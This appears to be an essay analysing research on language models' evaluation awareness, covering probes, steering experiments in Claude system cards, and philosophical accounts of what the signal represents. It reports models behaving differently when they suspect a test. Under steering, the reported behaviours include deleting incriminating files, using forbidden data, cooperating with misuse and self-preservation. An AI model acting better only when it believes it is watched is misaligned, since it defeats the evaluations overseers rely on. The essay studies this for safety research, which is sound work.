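The standard probe almost always classifies prompts by their format, and the results are nearly the same at the other layers Devbunova reports. Several controls make other explanations unlikely. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark items and chat messages, because the chat messages were originally less than half as long. Some early rewrites accidentally included an answer, and removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe flagged from 55–70% to 94–95%. When DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe flagged almost none of them.

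That last control is also evidence against *constructed scenario*. DeepSeek produced both the academic and the multiple-choice versions, so any reason to call one set constructed also applies to the other. *Benchmark form* fits the results best for this direction in this model.

The paired probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learns the underlying concept of an evaluation once format no longer predicts the label, but it may instead have learned where the texts came from. The opening turn of a dialogue is a remark from one person to another, such as asking whether a seat is free. Without the rest of the conversation and the possible continuations, there is nothing left to reason about, and it is hard to see how the remark tests anyone. Devbunova does call this cell an approximation. A probe could reach 100% on it by detecting that these short remarks aren't requests to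 a chatbot.

The 7.2% has a similar problem. Every deployment prompt in benchmark format came from DeepSeek, while people published the genuine benchmark items. The probe could therefore separate the two kinds of prompt by DeepSeek's phrasing, or by the topics people bring to a chatbot. Testing the probe on a held-out fifth of the data doesn't rule this out, because that fifth came from the same four sources.

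*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* offers some support for this suspicion. It analyzes features from a sparse autoencoder for another model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, and one feature has an average activation of 12.3 on the genuine benchmark items, 1.7 on the rewritten chat messages and 0.04 on the dialogue turns. So at least one model has a state that distinguishes published benchmark items from DeepSeek's versions of user requests, and that state plainly doesn't represent evaluations in general. To rule this explanation out for the paired probe, a researcher could have DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark items too, then test the probe on benchmarks, dialogues and chat logs from sources it had never seen. If the probe still did as well, there would be a much stronger case that it detects something beyond dataset origin.

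### Probe error and model error

The paired probe applies the label "deployment" to most of the rewritten chat messages that the standard probe labels "evaluation". Both probes receive the same activation for a given message from the same frozen model, so when they disagree, at least one label must misdescribe whatever the model represents about evaluation, if it represents anything of the kind. The standard probe's label is therefore not enough to show that the model has mistaken a message for a test.

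The standard and paired probes must have picked out different directions. For the standard probe, most of the rewritten messages lie above the threshold and all the dialogue turns lie below it. For the paired probe, the dialogue turns lie above the threshold and most of the rewritten messages lie below it. Different thresholds along a single direction couldn't produce this reversal, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the two groups.

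A small example shows how this can happen in a model that represents context perfectly well. Suppose the model has one state for format and an independent one for context. A benchmark item has the value 3 for format and 1 for context, and a chat message has 0 for both. The difference in means is then (3, 1), before scaling, which gives each prompt the score

3 × format + 1 × context

A benchmark item scores 10 and a chat message scores 0, so the natural threshold is 5. A user's request in benchmark format, with values (3, 0), scores 9, so the probe classifies it as an evaluation. A casual test, with values (0, 1), scores 1, so the probe classifies it as deployment. These are the standard probe's two failures, although the model's context state was correct in both cases. The probe failed because format changed the activations more than context did, and the training data didn't teach it to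 ignore format.

The standard probe's false alarms therefore don't show that the model itself makes false alarms, or that it lacks a representation of context. Devbunova is careful not to claim that it lacks one. The paired probe's success doesn't show that the model has such a representation either, because the probe's "context" value could reflect which dataset a prompt came from.

Noël shows that changing the training prompts can change the resulting direction substantially, even when the dataset stays the same. Noël wrote six ways of framing a prompt as an evaluation and six ways of framing it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Noël then wrapped each pair around the same task text and computed one direction per pair in each of ten models. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings,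 built on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

A direction depends heavily on how the researcher announces an evaluation and hardly at all on which tasks the researcher uses. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in direction to something common to all the framings, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. The common part is a more promising candidate for a representation of testing than any single direction, though all 36 pairs could also share a proximal cue.

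The choice of direction can even reverse a published conclusion about whether larger models have a stronger signal. When Noël kept one framing of evaluation fixed and changed the wording for ordinary use, the correlation between probe score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82 across four Qwen 2.5 models. Earlier studies disagree on this question, and Noël's results span the correlations reported on both sides. A report that "the signal" was high or low on a prompt is therefore incomplete unless it identifies which direction was measured.

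### Answers and activations in 37 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compares models' answers with probe results across 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training models to follow instructions mattered more than size, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07.

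The researchers then gave models Devbunova's prompts, and the models lost most of this ability. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on the transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 and 0.508. Both tended to classify prompts in benchmark format as evaluations, whether they came from a benchmark or a chat user.

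The figure of 0.622 should be interpreted with some care. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, which is further from 0.5, so its answers ordered the prompts quite systematically, but in the opposite direction to the labels. The cells also contained different numbers of prompts, so a model answering purely by format wouldn't necessarily score exactly 0.5. Calling an isolated remark from a dialogue "deployment" is reasonable, even though it is scored as wrong.

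For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's answers were at chance, while Devbunova's paired probe was nearly perfect. The model may represent the context without expressing it, or the probe may have found dataset differences unrelated to the question, which the model had no reason to mention. Probes that were never trained on these prompts give a fairer comparison. For ten Gemma models, probes built from a separate set of contrasting prompts scored between 0.631 and 0.752 at their best layers. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's probe scored 0.718, while its answers scored 0.508. The probes do seem to detect a modest signal in these models after format is separated from context, but for most of the models the average score over all layers was close to chance.

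The most impressive probe result comes from rewritten SAD items. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma2-9B-Instruct's activations for the original items, then tested it on rewritten versions of items it hadn't seen. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% on the originals to as low as 33.8% on the rewrites, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The researchers conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answers but not its internal distinction between evaluation and deployment.

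The result is weaker evidence about content than it looks, because these rewrites only add the same block of text before or after every item. One version asks for an answer in a fixed format with reasoning that will be evaluated, and others state that the assistant is an AI undergoing testing. The items themselves remain, so a probe that had learned to separate synthetic multiple-choice questions from user requests could still do so. A simple difference-in-means probe stayed near chance on the same data. The researchers take this to rule out leakage between the training and test items, but logistic regression could still be finding a difference in surface form that the simpler method misses.

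If the signal is about *being tested*, an announcement that the assistant is undergoing testing should raise it on every item. AUROC can't detect a uniform rise because it depends only on how items rank against each other, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A signal that rose sharply after the announcement and one that didn't change could therefore both have an AUROC of 0.99. The researchers could distinguish them by comparing the signal on each item before and after the announcement.

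The rest of the feature analysis suggests that the signal responds to formatting. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, no single feature had a cosine above 0.20 with the probe's direction. Two of the features aligned with evaluation corresponded to digits and capital letters. Another feature was more active on evaluation prompts (23.1 on average) than on deployment prompts (15.9). But among the evaluation prompts, it averaged 1.6 on benchmark items and 44.6 on dialogue turns, so "evaluation feature" would be a poor name for it. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, and because the model is so small, the results are weak evidence about the larger models.

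### Whether safety benchmarks raise the signal

If the signal responded only to lettered options, it would stay low on many safety tests, which consist of harmful requests or invented workplace stories. The evidence on this conflicts. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither classified any of them as an evaluation. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, by contrast, the probe classified most prompts from three of four deception datasets as tests: 100% for insider trading, 94% for deliberate underperformance and 81% for role-playing. For the fourth dataset, about lying, the figure was 37%.

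These results may be compatible. A typical harmful request is a short instruction that a real user might send, while the insider trading prompts are long conversations set in an invented firm. The researchers suggest that the 37% for harmful requests is lower because those prompts are concise and resemble real situations. All four datasets exist to evaluate models, so the pattern fits a signal for contrived-looking prompts better than a signal for being tested. In two of the datasets, conversations in which the model had acted deceptively also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. The deceptive and honest conversations differed only in what happened in them, not in whether they were tests or invented. The researchers say that this needs more investigation.

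But the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain everything. StrongREJECT is another collection of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its transcripts to be evaluations at least 90% of the time on each of four questions. Their transcripts include a reply as well as a request, their model is much larger than Devbunova's, and they asked it directly, and any of these differences could matter. A good next step would be to run both studies' probes on the same harmful requests in the same open model and compare the results with the model's answers.

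Li and colleagues' results also show that "evaluation" can involve more than one judgement. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty, and obtained AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Some questions are about origin, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting, and others are about purpose, such as whether the motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. On software tasks from SWE-bench and office tasks from GDPval, GPT-5.4 gave the evaluation answer more than 89% of the time when asked about origin, but at most 5% of the time when asked about purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the evaluation answer nearly every time to both kinds of question.

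In its answers, GPT-5.4 treats those tasks as practical work that also comes from a test suite. This is evidence about answers, not activations, but researchers could try something similar with an open model by fitting one direction to its answers about origin and another to its answers about purpose, then checking whether the two coincide. If they didn't, it would be a mistake to expect a single direction to show what the model represents about evaluation.

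### What the labels record

All these experiments depend on labels that don't indicate whether anyone is testing the model. For example, a message labeled "deployment" may come from a chat log, where a user sent it to get help. In the experiment, a researcher sends it to another model only to study that model, just as with the benchmark items.

*Being tested* is either true of every prompt in Devbunova's experiment or true of none. It is true of all of them if recording activations counts as testing, and of none, including the benchmark items, if a test requires someone to assess the model's answer, because the recordings stop before the model gives one. AUROC compares two classes, so it couldn't be calculated with correct labels for *being tested*. When researchers instead ask a model to classify prompts and they score its replies, every prompt is a test, including those from chat logs.

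The labels record where a text came from or how it looks. The deployment transcripts that Li and colleagues used include 30 based on prompts from WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' tasks, and 20 from people trying to provoke bad behaviour from a chatbot. Both the evaluation and the deployment examples include material from a dataset called Real Toxicity Prompts. These choices are defensible if the aim is to include difficult or unpleasant conversations among the deployment examples, but they make it hard to say what single fact the labels stand for.

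Li and colleagues also show how strongly a transcript's style can affect whether models judge it to be an evaluation. They had six models judge coding conversations that all counted as deployment, and found that which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in the verdicts. In a follow-up, the judges saw only a user's first message and one reply. When GPT-5.4 had written the reply, they answered that it was an evaluation about 72% of the time. This fell to about 41% when each judge wrote its own reply to the same messages, which kept the users' purposes the same.

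Wrong labels can also cause a sensible answer to be scored as an error. After the announcement that the assistant was undergoing testing, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy on the SAD items fell by about 15 percentage points. That figure averages two opposite changes, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* lists separately. Accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the items labelled testing and fell by 57 points on those labelled deployment, because the model called many more items tests. But the announcement was true of every item, so if the question is whether the model is being tested, its answers had arguably become more accurate.

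The experiments are still useful, because a replayed benchmark item can show how a model responds to the kind of text that usually comes from a test. Benchmark items are used as tests far more often than chat messages are, so a signal about *being tested* should separate the two. A signal about *benchmark form* should separate them as well. A false-alarm rate such as 94.5% measures disagreement with a label for the prompt's origin, so it isn't the rate at which the model is wrong about being tested.

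A decisive experiment would need three labels for each run: the text's form, whether somebody made up the situation, and whether anyone would assess the model's answer on that occasion. Anyone can check the form by reading the text, but the second label requires a record of how the text came about, and the researchers would have to fix the third before sending the prompt. For the untested runs, they could use live requests from consenting participants who actually wanted the answers, and software could log the signal without anyone scoring the answers. For the tested runs, evaluators would collect and score the answers.

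Each prompt would also have to contain some indication of its purpose. For example, a student could paste in an old exam question and say they are revising, a novelist could send a contrived office drama and say it is for a book, and an evaluator could send a customer's genuine message and truthfully add that the reply will be graded. A signal about *benchmark form* should be high only for the student's prompt, one about *constructed scenario* only for the novelist's, and one about *being tested* only for the evaluator's. The researchers could add a real request from a teacher who mentions grading essays, to check that the word "graded" isn't what raises the signal.

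Researchers would need to fit the direction beforehand, keep it fixed, and report its level for each kind of prompt as well as any AUROC. They would also need many wordings of each explanation. Noël estimates how reliably probe scores compare different models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and finds a reliability of 0.018 for the usual design with a single wording. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

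## What the signal does to behaviour

Researchers steer the evaluation-awareness representation and observe the output to test whether the model's later computation depends on it, which probes can't show. If it didn't, there would be little reason to say that the model represents anything with it, let alone that someone is testing the model.

### Conditions for representing something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property, which Yetman quotes. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Yetman sets four conditions instead. A state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

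1. R carries information about z;
2. S can exploit that information;
3. exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances;
4. R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, as part of the causal process that produces it.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printing factory had available. Someone who navigates by the map does nothing related to ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

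Harding holds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that an accurate map will reliably get you lost if you line it up the wrong way round, and that a map with only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for beliefs, also finds the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. The condition wouldn't help us decide what the signal represents, because every candidate allows for error. Even if the signal represents *benchmark form*, it could be wrong by staying low on a prompt with lettered options.

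Yetman's third condition is harder to apply, because you need to know which behaviour counts as z-related. Suppose a high signal makes a model refuse to delete incriminating files in an invented company. The refusal could be related to testing, fiction or wrongdoing, and the signal might meet all four conditions for each. Yetman says the account is neutral on whether language models represent only features of text or features of the wider world.

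### What steering can reveal

Steering can show that a model uses its evaluation-awareness direction, but not whether that direction is about being tested or about prompts that look artificial. It changes the activations but not the prompt, where the prompt came from or what the answer is for, and the later layers receive the same numbers whatever the direction is about. Similarly, if you push the needle of a car's fuel gauge to "empty" by hand, the driver will probably pull into a petrol station. This shows that the driver uses the gauge, but not whether the needle is about the fuel or the float in the tank, because you moved it without changing either.

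The driver's reaction is still some evidence of what the fuel gauge represents, because the driver buys petrol and doesn't open the tank to inspect the float. Yetman quotes a similar point from the philosopher Rosa Cao, that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content. So we can use each candidate content to predict behaviour, provided we also assume what the model does with that content.

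Besides the three candidates, the signal could mean *this user is attempting misuse*. Many safety tests are attempts to get a model to do harm, so a misuse signal would separate them from most ordinary use. Such a signal would be correct if it activated on a real criminal's request and wrong if it activated on a harmless exam question.

| Content of the signal | If researchers strengthen it | If researchers suppress it |
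|---|---|---|
| Benchmark form | Bare letters and fixed formats, even for ordinary requests | More conversational answers to exam questions, little change on workplace stories |
| Constructed scenario | Real events treated as invented, so less concern about harm | Invented events treated as real, so more concern about harm |
| Being tested | The behaviour the model shows to graders, even in ordinary use | The behaviour it shows to ordinary users, even in tests |
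| Attempted misuse | Refusals of harmless requests | More help with harmful requests, whether or not they are tests |

These predictions depend heavily on the assumed behaviour. For example, the second row assumes that a model is less careful to avoid harm when the people affected are invented. A model that had learned to treat contrived dilemmas as traps would instead become more careful when researchers strengthened a signal for *constructed scenario* and less careful when they suppressed it. A single result can therefore fit almost any account of what the signal represents, given a suitable assumption about how the model responds to it, so a pattern across several kinds of behaviour is more informative.

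### Suppressing the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published alongside the model, describes how the company's researchers looked for changes inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then ranked its features by how much their average activation grew between an early version of the model and the final one on several sets of prompts.

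One set was 100 "synthetic honeypots", invented situations that give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" grew most on these prompts. It also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on one about financial crimes and fifth on one about blackmail, where "machine-generated text" ranked first and "fictional content and entities" ranked seventh. The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

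Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model increasingly recognised tests internally. The feature labels suggest that, but they can be misleading. The feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" is active on false statements and fabricated terms, and it makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely in the output. A honeypot is a fake situation, but many honeypots also involve fraud, so the feature could be strongly active because someone in the emails is falsifying accounts, whether or not the emails are genuine. Other features in the same top ten had labels about refusals, harmful "how to" requests and prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack a model's instructions. This evidence fits a model that got better at noticing wrongdoing at least as well as one that got better at noticing tests.

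The researchers then suppressed fourteen directions, one at a time, by subtracting each from the activations at every token. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of prompts, some about fiction and some about testing. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence about a real scenario. Another contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having a conversation with a user.

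| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features scaled to the same length. These reduced mentions less and never produced a misaligned action, so the effect isn't just damage from a large push. The research sabotage result is much weaker, because it rests on one or a few bad outcomes in 50 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering.

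In one honeypot, the model works for a company whose techniques it has been passing to students, and it can delete the evidence. The unsteered model refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction from the testing pair, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model normally reasons about its misbehaviour in such scenarios, but it didn't reason about this deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

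The random features don't rule out every uninteresting explanation. Suppose a direction v is an equal mixture of a direction e for evaluation and a direction g for good conduct, at right angles to each other and all of length one:

v = (e + g) / √2

Subtracting αv then moves the activations by about −0.71α along each of them, and the change in behaviour could come entirely from g. Random features wouldn't reveal this, because they almost never contain much of g. Anthropic considers this explanation less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is reasonable for the prompt pairs but less convincing for "fake or suspicious content", since behaving well when invited to join a fraud includes noticing the fraud.

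Subtraction can also overshoot. Suppose ordinary prompts have a value of 1 along some direction and honeypots have a value of 4. Subtracting 3 brings a honeypot down to the ordinary value, but subtracting 8 brings it to −4, a value that perhaps no prompt produces. The researchers chose strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly garbling the output. A model steered that far may not behave as it would if it took the situation to be real.

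The researchers repeated the experiment in audits, in which another AI model leads Claude through a long invented situation. Suppressing either "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of bad behaviour in these audits. In one, Claude trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

These results go against the table's prediction for *constructed scenario*. A model that started to treat invented events as real should have become more careful, but this one became less careful. The reading could still be right if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to treat contrived dilemmas as traps. This is plausible because Anthropic later disclosed that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots. A model rewarded for refusing in such prompts could learn to refuse whenever a prompt looks contrived, without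 representing anyone as testing it. Anthropic left those prompts out when it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Suppressing similar directions in that model made it mention tests less but barely changed how often it misbehaved.

Steering experiments also don't show how much the features affect behaviour when the model isn't steered. To find out, the researchers collected ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features of most interest predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that Yetman's fourth condition holds without steering, but Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

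### Claude Opus 4.6 and attempted misuse

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment with four directions. The researchers kept the testing pair and the fictional-versus-real pair, and took two more directions from sets of prompts that explicitly describe the situation as either an evaluation or ordinary use. They steered at every layer, at about a tenth of the strength of a typical activation. Their controls came from neutral pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

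In the audits, only suppressing the testing pair's direction had a clear effect. It moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often, while suppressing the other three directions or the controls did much less. At first sight, this supports *being tested* over *constructed scenario*, because suppressing a direction about fiction hardly changed behaviour.

This argument has several problems. The sentences in the testing pair differ in more than testing, since only one describes the conversation as simulated. Suppressing the direction also pushes the model towards ordinary conversation with a user, which might make it more eager to help. Two other directions that contrasted evaluation with ordinary use had only small effects. If the model's behaviour depended on a single state about being tested, their effects should have been similar to the testing direction's,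 unless they captured that state poorly. In Sonnet 4.5, the fictional-versus-real direction was among the most effective in the audits, so the results for the two models don't give a consistent ranking of fiction and testing.

The largest increases in misbehaviour were in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Self-preservation and unprompted deception of users increased less. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in the tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, as did flattery of users. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been deliberately underperforming on them.

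Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real users, so its caution would carry over.

Under that interpretation, the signal could be about being tested, with later layers treating a test as a sign of attempted misuse because many tests involve it. Or it could be about suspicious requests in general, including real ones. Consumer-based theories of content seem to favour the second option, because a refusal is successful if the request was harmful, whoever sent it.

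The misuse reading explains why the largest increases involved misuse, but it doesn't explain the small increase in self-preservation. Another test also counts against it. That test used system prompts with instructions to mislead a user subtly, which is also attempted misuse, and the model's cooperation stayed near zero. These counterexamples are not decisive, because a model may refuse for several independent reasons, and removing one of them needn't change what it does.

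The narrowness of the effect also matters for whether the signal meets the general conditions on representation. Harding makes representation relative to a task. On that view, the signal could represent *being tested* when the model deals with harmful requests and represent nothing when the model answers biology questions. Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto helps you get from any point in the city to any other. By that standard, a signal that affects little besides whether the model cooperates with misuse is a poor candidate for a general representation of being tested.

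However, steering may not have fully suppressed the signal. The researchers examined the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. With steering, Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned a test in its output, but the oracle's descriptions still mentioned an evaluation fairly often. Behaviour that didn't change under steering may therefore have depended on information about testing that remained in the activations.

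To find out whether the direction represents misuse or being tested, researchers could suppress it on harmful requests from real users that show no sign of a test, and on harmless tests where the model is known to work harder when it expects a grade. Suppressing it should change the model's behaviour only on the harmful requests if the direction represents misuse, and on the harmless tests if it represents being tested.

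### Steering a behaviour unrelated to harm

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of misuse by teaching a model a harmless habit. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, they trained a model to use type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Part of the training consisted of documents that said the model had this habit and described a particular cue as a sure sign that it was being tested. They then steered the trained model with a direction taken from the model before this training. Suppressing that direction made the trained model write code as if it were in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Anthropic used the paper's contrasting prompts for two of its Opus 4.6 directions.

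Type hints have nothing to do with fraud or harmful requests, so a state that represents only *attempted misuse* probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers also decided in advance which behaviour would count as test-related, which makes Yetman's third condition easier to apply. But invented prompts and tests appear together in most of a model's training text about evaluations, so the result doesn't distinguish *constructed scenario* from *being tested*.

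It is tempting to conclude that the new cue had come to activate an old state, which would be evidence of the recruitment that Dretske's account of distal content requires. Steering alone doesn't show this. Suppose the model writes type hints when r + c is above 2, where r is the value along the old direction and c comes from a separate pathway that training created for the cue. The cue might work in either of two ways:

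| How the cue works | r | c | Total | Total after subtracting 3 from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It activates the old state | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| It uses a new pathway | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The type hints disappear in both cases, but the cue activates the existing state in only one. To find out which case is real, researchers would measure r with the cue present and without steering. A rise in r would be evidence that the training had connected a new cue to the existing state.

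Steering can also change how often a model mentions testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports results from Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) for QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. The model showed awareness of a test in 17.8% of its responses. Strengthening the signal raised this to 58.0%, and suppressing the signal lowered it to 0.8%. Writing about tests is more closely related to testing than refusing a request is, but steering could produce this change just by making certain words more likely. Abdelnabi and Salem also found that steering changed how readily models complied with harmful requests, but the direction varied by model.

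### Hypothetical, real and graded requests

Researchers can also tell a model that a request is hypothetical, real or graded, without changing its activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes an experiment in which 35 open models received 200 harmful requests, first in their original form and then with four different framings. Another language model judged whether each response complied.

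The models complied with the original requests 18.0% of the time on average. Telling them that "a grader will assess your response" reduced compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8. Averaged over all the models, neither of the remaining two framings changed compliance by more than 0.1 points, though presenting the request as a hypothetical situation increased it in a few models, with the largest increase, 30.1 points, in Qwen2-7B.

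The results depended heavily on the method of judging. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect according to the judge model, but only one did according to a keyword search of the responses. By the keyword measure, the framing about a real situation lowered compliance by only 0.6 points. A response can avoid the usual refusal words without giving any real help, so the judge model may well be more accurate, but the larger effects are reliable only if its judgments are.

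These results partly distinguish the behavioural effect of a *constructed scenario* from that of *being tested*. In the models that responded to the hypothetical framing, calling a request hypothetical made compliance more likely, while the sentence about a grader generally made it less likely. If a model treated "this is invented" and "this is a test" as the same information, we would expect both to shift compliance in the same direction.

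If models behave better because they think they are being tested, telling them that the situation is real should make them less careful, but it reduced compliance slightly more than mentioning a grader did. Perhaps both statements make the consequences of the answer seem more serious. Another possibility is that models treat the claim that a situation is real as a sign of a test, since people with real problems seldom say that they are real. In that case, the claim would raise the evaluation signal. Researchers could check this by measuring the signal under each framing. Without that measurement, the experiment doesn't show what the signal represents.

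The same study compares responses to 2,587 pairs of prompts in more detail for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% for tasks framed as real to 10.7% for the same tasks framed as hypothetical. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous responses replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. Signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. So this model seems to associate hypothetical situations with tests, yet it refused less often in those situations.

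Steering produced a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers simultaneously added to three layers a direction derived from prompts contrasting evaluation with ordinary use. Steering towards evaluation raised the model's compliance with 200 harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. Steering at a single layer hardly changed how well three other models distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones, so a weak result from one layer doesn't rule out that a model uses the signal.

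Suppressing evaluation-related directions sometimes made the Claude models behave worse, but it made this Llama model behave more safely. Both could have a state about *being tested* and respond to it differently. But the Llama result also fits *constructed scenario*, if the model is less likely to avoid harm in an invented situation, and *benchmark form*, if the model has learned to answer test questions. The sentence about a grader is some evidence against *being tested* here, because it reduced compliance on average, while steering towards "evaluation" increased it. However, that average covers 35 models, and this one might not have followed it.

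The models that were best at telling evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones changed their behaviour least in response to the framings. The rank correlation was −0.79, and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for model size. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which models detect a test and then behave better. Perhaps good detectors already recognise harmful requests from a benchmark as tests, so being told about a grader adds nothing. Or the training that makes a model good at recognising tests may also make its refusals firmer, without either effect depending on the other.

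A better experiment would combine the framings in a single open model. Researchers would describe each request as either invented or real, and separately say that someone will or won't grade the answer. They would measure the signal in all four conditions, along with compliance, effort and answer format. Then they would remove the framings, strengthen the signal by steering, and see which framing's effects the steering most resembles. If steering resembles the effect of expecting a grade, *being tested* is a better candidate than *constructed scenario* for what the signal represents. But the model would have learned about the grader from a sentence in the prompt, so a signal that represented only *text typical of tests* could produce the same match.

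## Whether links to words and inferences settle the content

Someone who thinks the evaluation-awareness representation is about *being tested* has an argument that doesn't depend on what causes the signal or what training rewarded. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report, an automated auditor tried to get the model to agree blindly with its politics. After some back and forth, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". It called the evaluators out or refused to answer about 13% of the time. The word "testing" is about tests, whatever leads a person or a model to write it, so perhaps the state behind the sentence is about tests too. The argument has four premises:

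1. Some models write sentences such as "I think you're testing me".
2. Strengthening the signal makes such sentences likelier.
3. In these sentences, "testing" has its ordinary public meaning.
4. A state that makes a word likelier shares the word's meaning.
5. So the signal is about being tested.

If the argument works, it solves both problems. A model that tells a genuine customer "you're testing me" has said something false, so false alarms count as errors. The content is also distal, since "test" doesn't mean "text that looks like a test". Steering experiments support the second premise in several models, but the third and fourth premises are much more controversial.

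### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", they have said something false. So their word "beech" refers to beeches, even though nothing they know distinguishes the two trees. This is because they defer to people who know more about trees.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain this case alongside Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but their words refer to different liquids because the words have different histories.

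Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, they would say nothing about anyone. A language model trained on that sentence refers to Peano, as Luke does, if it belongs to the community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual reasons for excluding models from that community unconvincing, but they don't claim to have settled whether models belong to it.

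Grindrod defends the third premise using two theories of language. In Gareth Evans's theory, the producers of a naming practice deal with the thing named and can add to what people know about it, while consumers only pick up information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all their words. In Millikan's theory, a word's meaning comes from the function that explains why people keep reproducing it. A model uses the word meaningfully if training made it sensitive to that function, so that the function helps explain why the model produces the word.

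The word "test" is an odd case for Evans's distinction between producers and consumers, because a model takes part in tests, whereas nobody alive has met Aristotle. But the model is still only a consumer of the word, since it learns which occasions are tests from text that people wrote.

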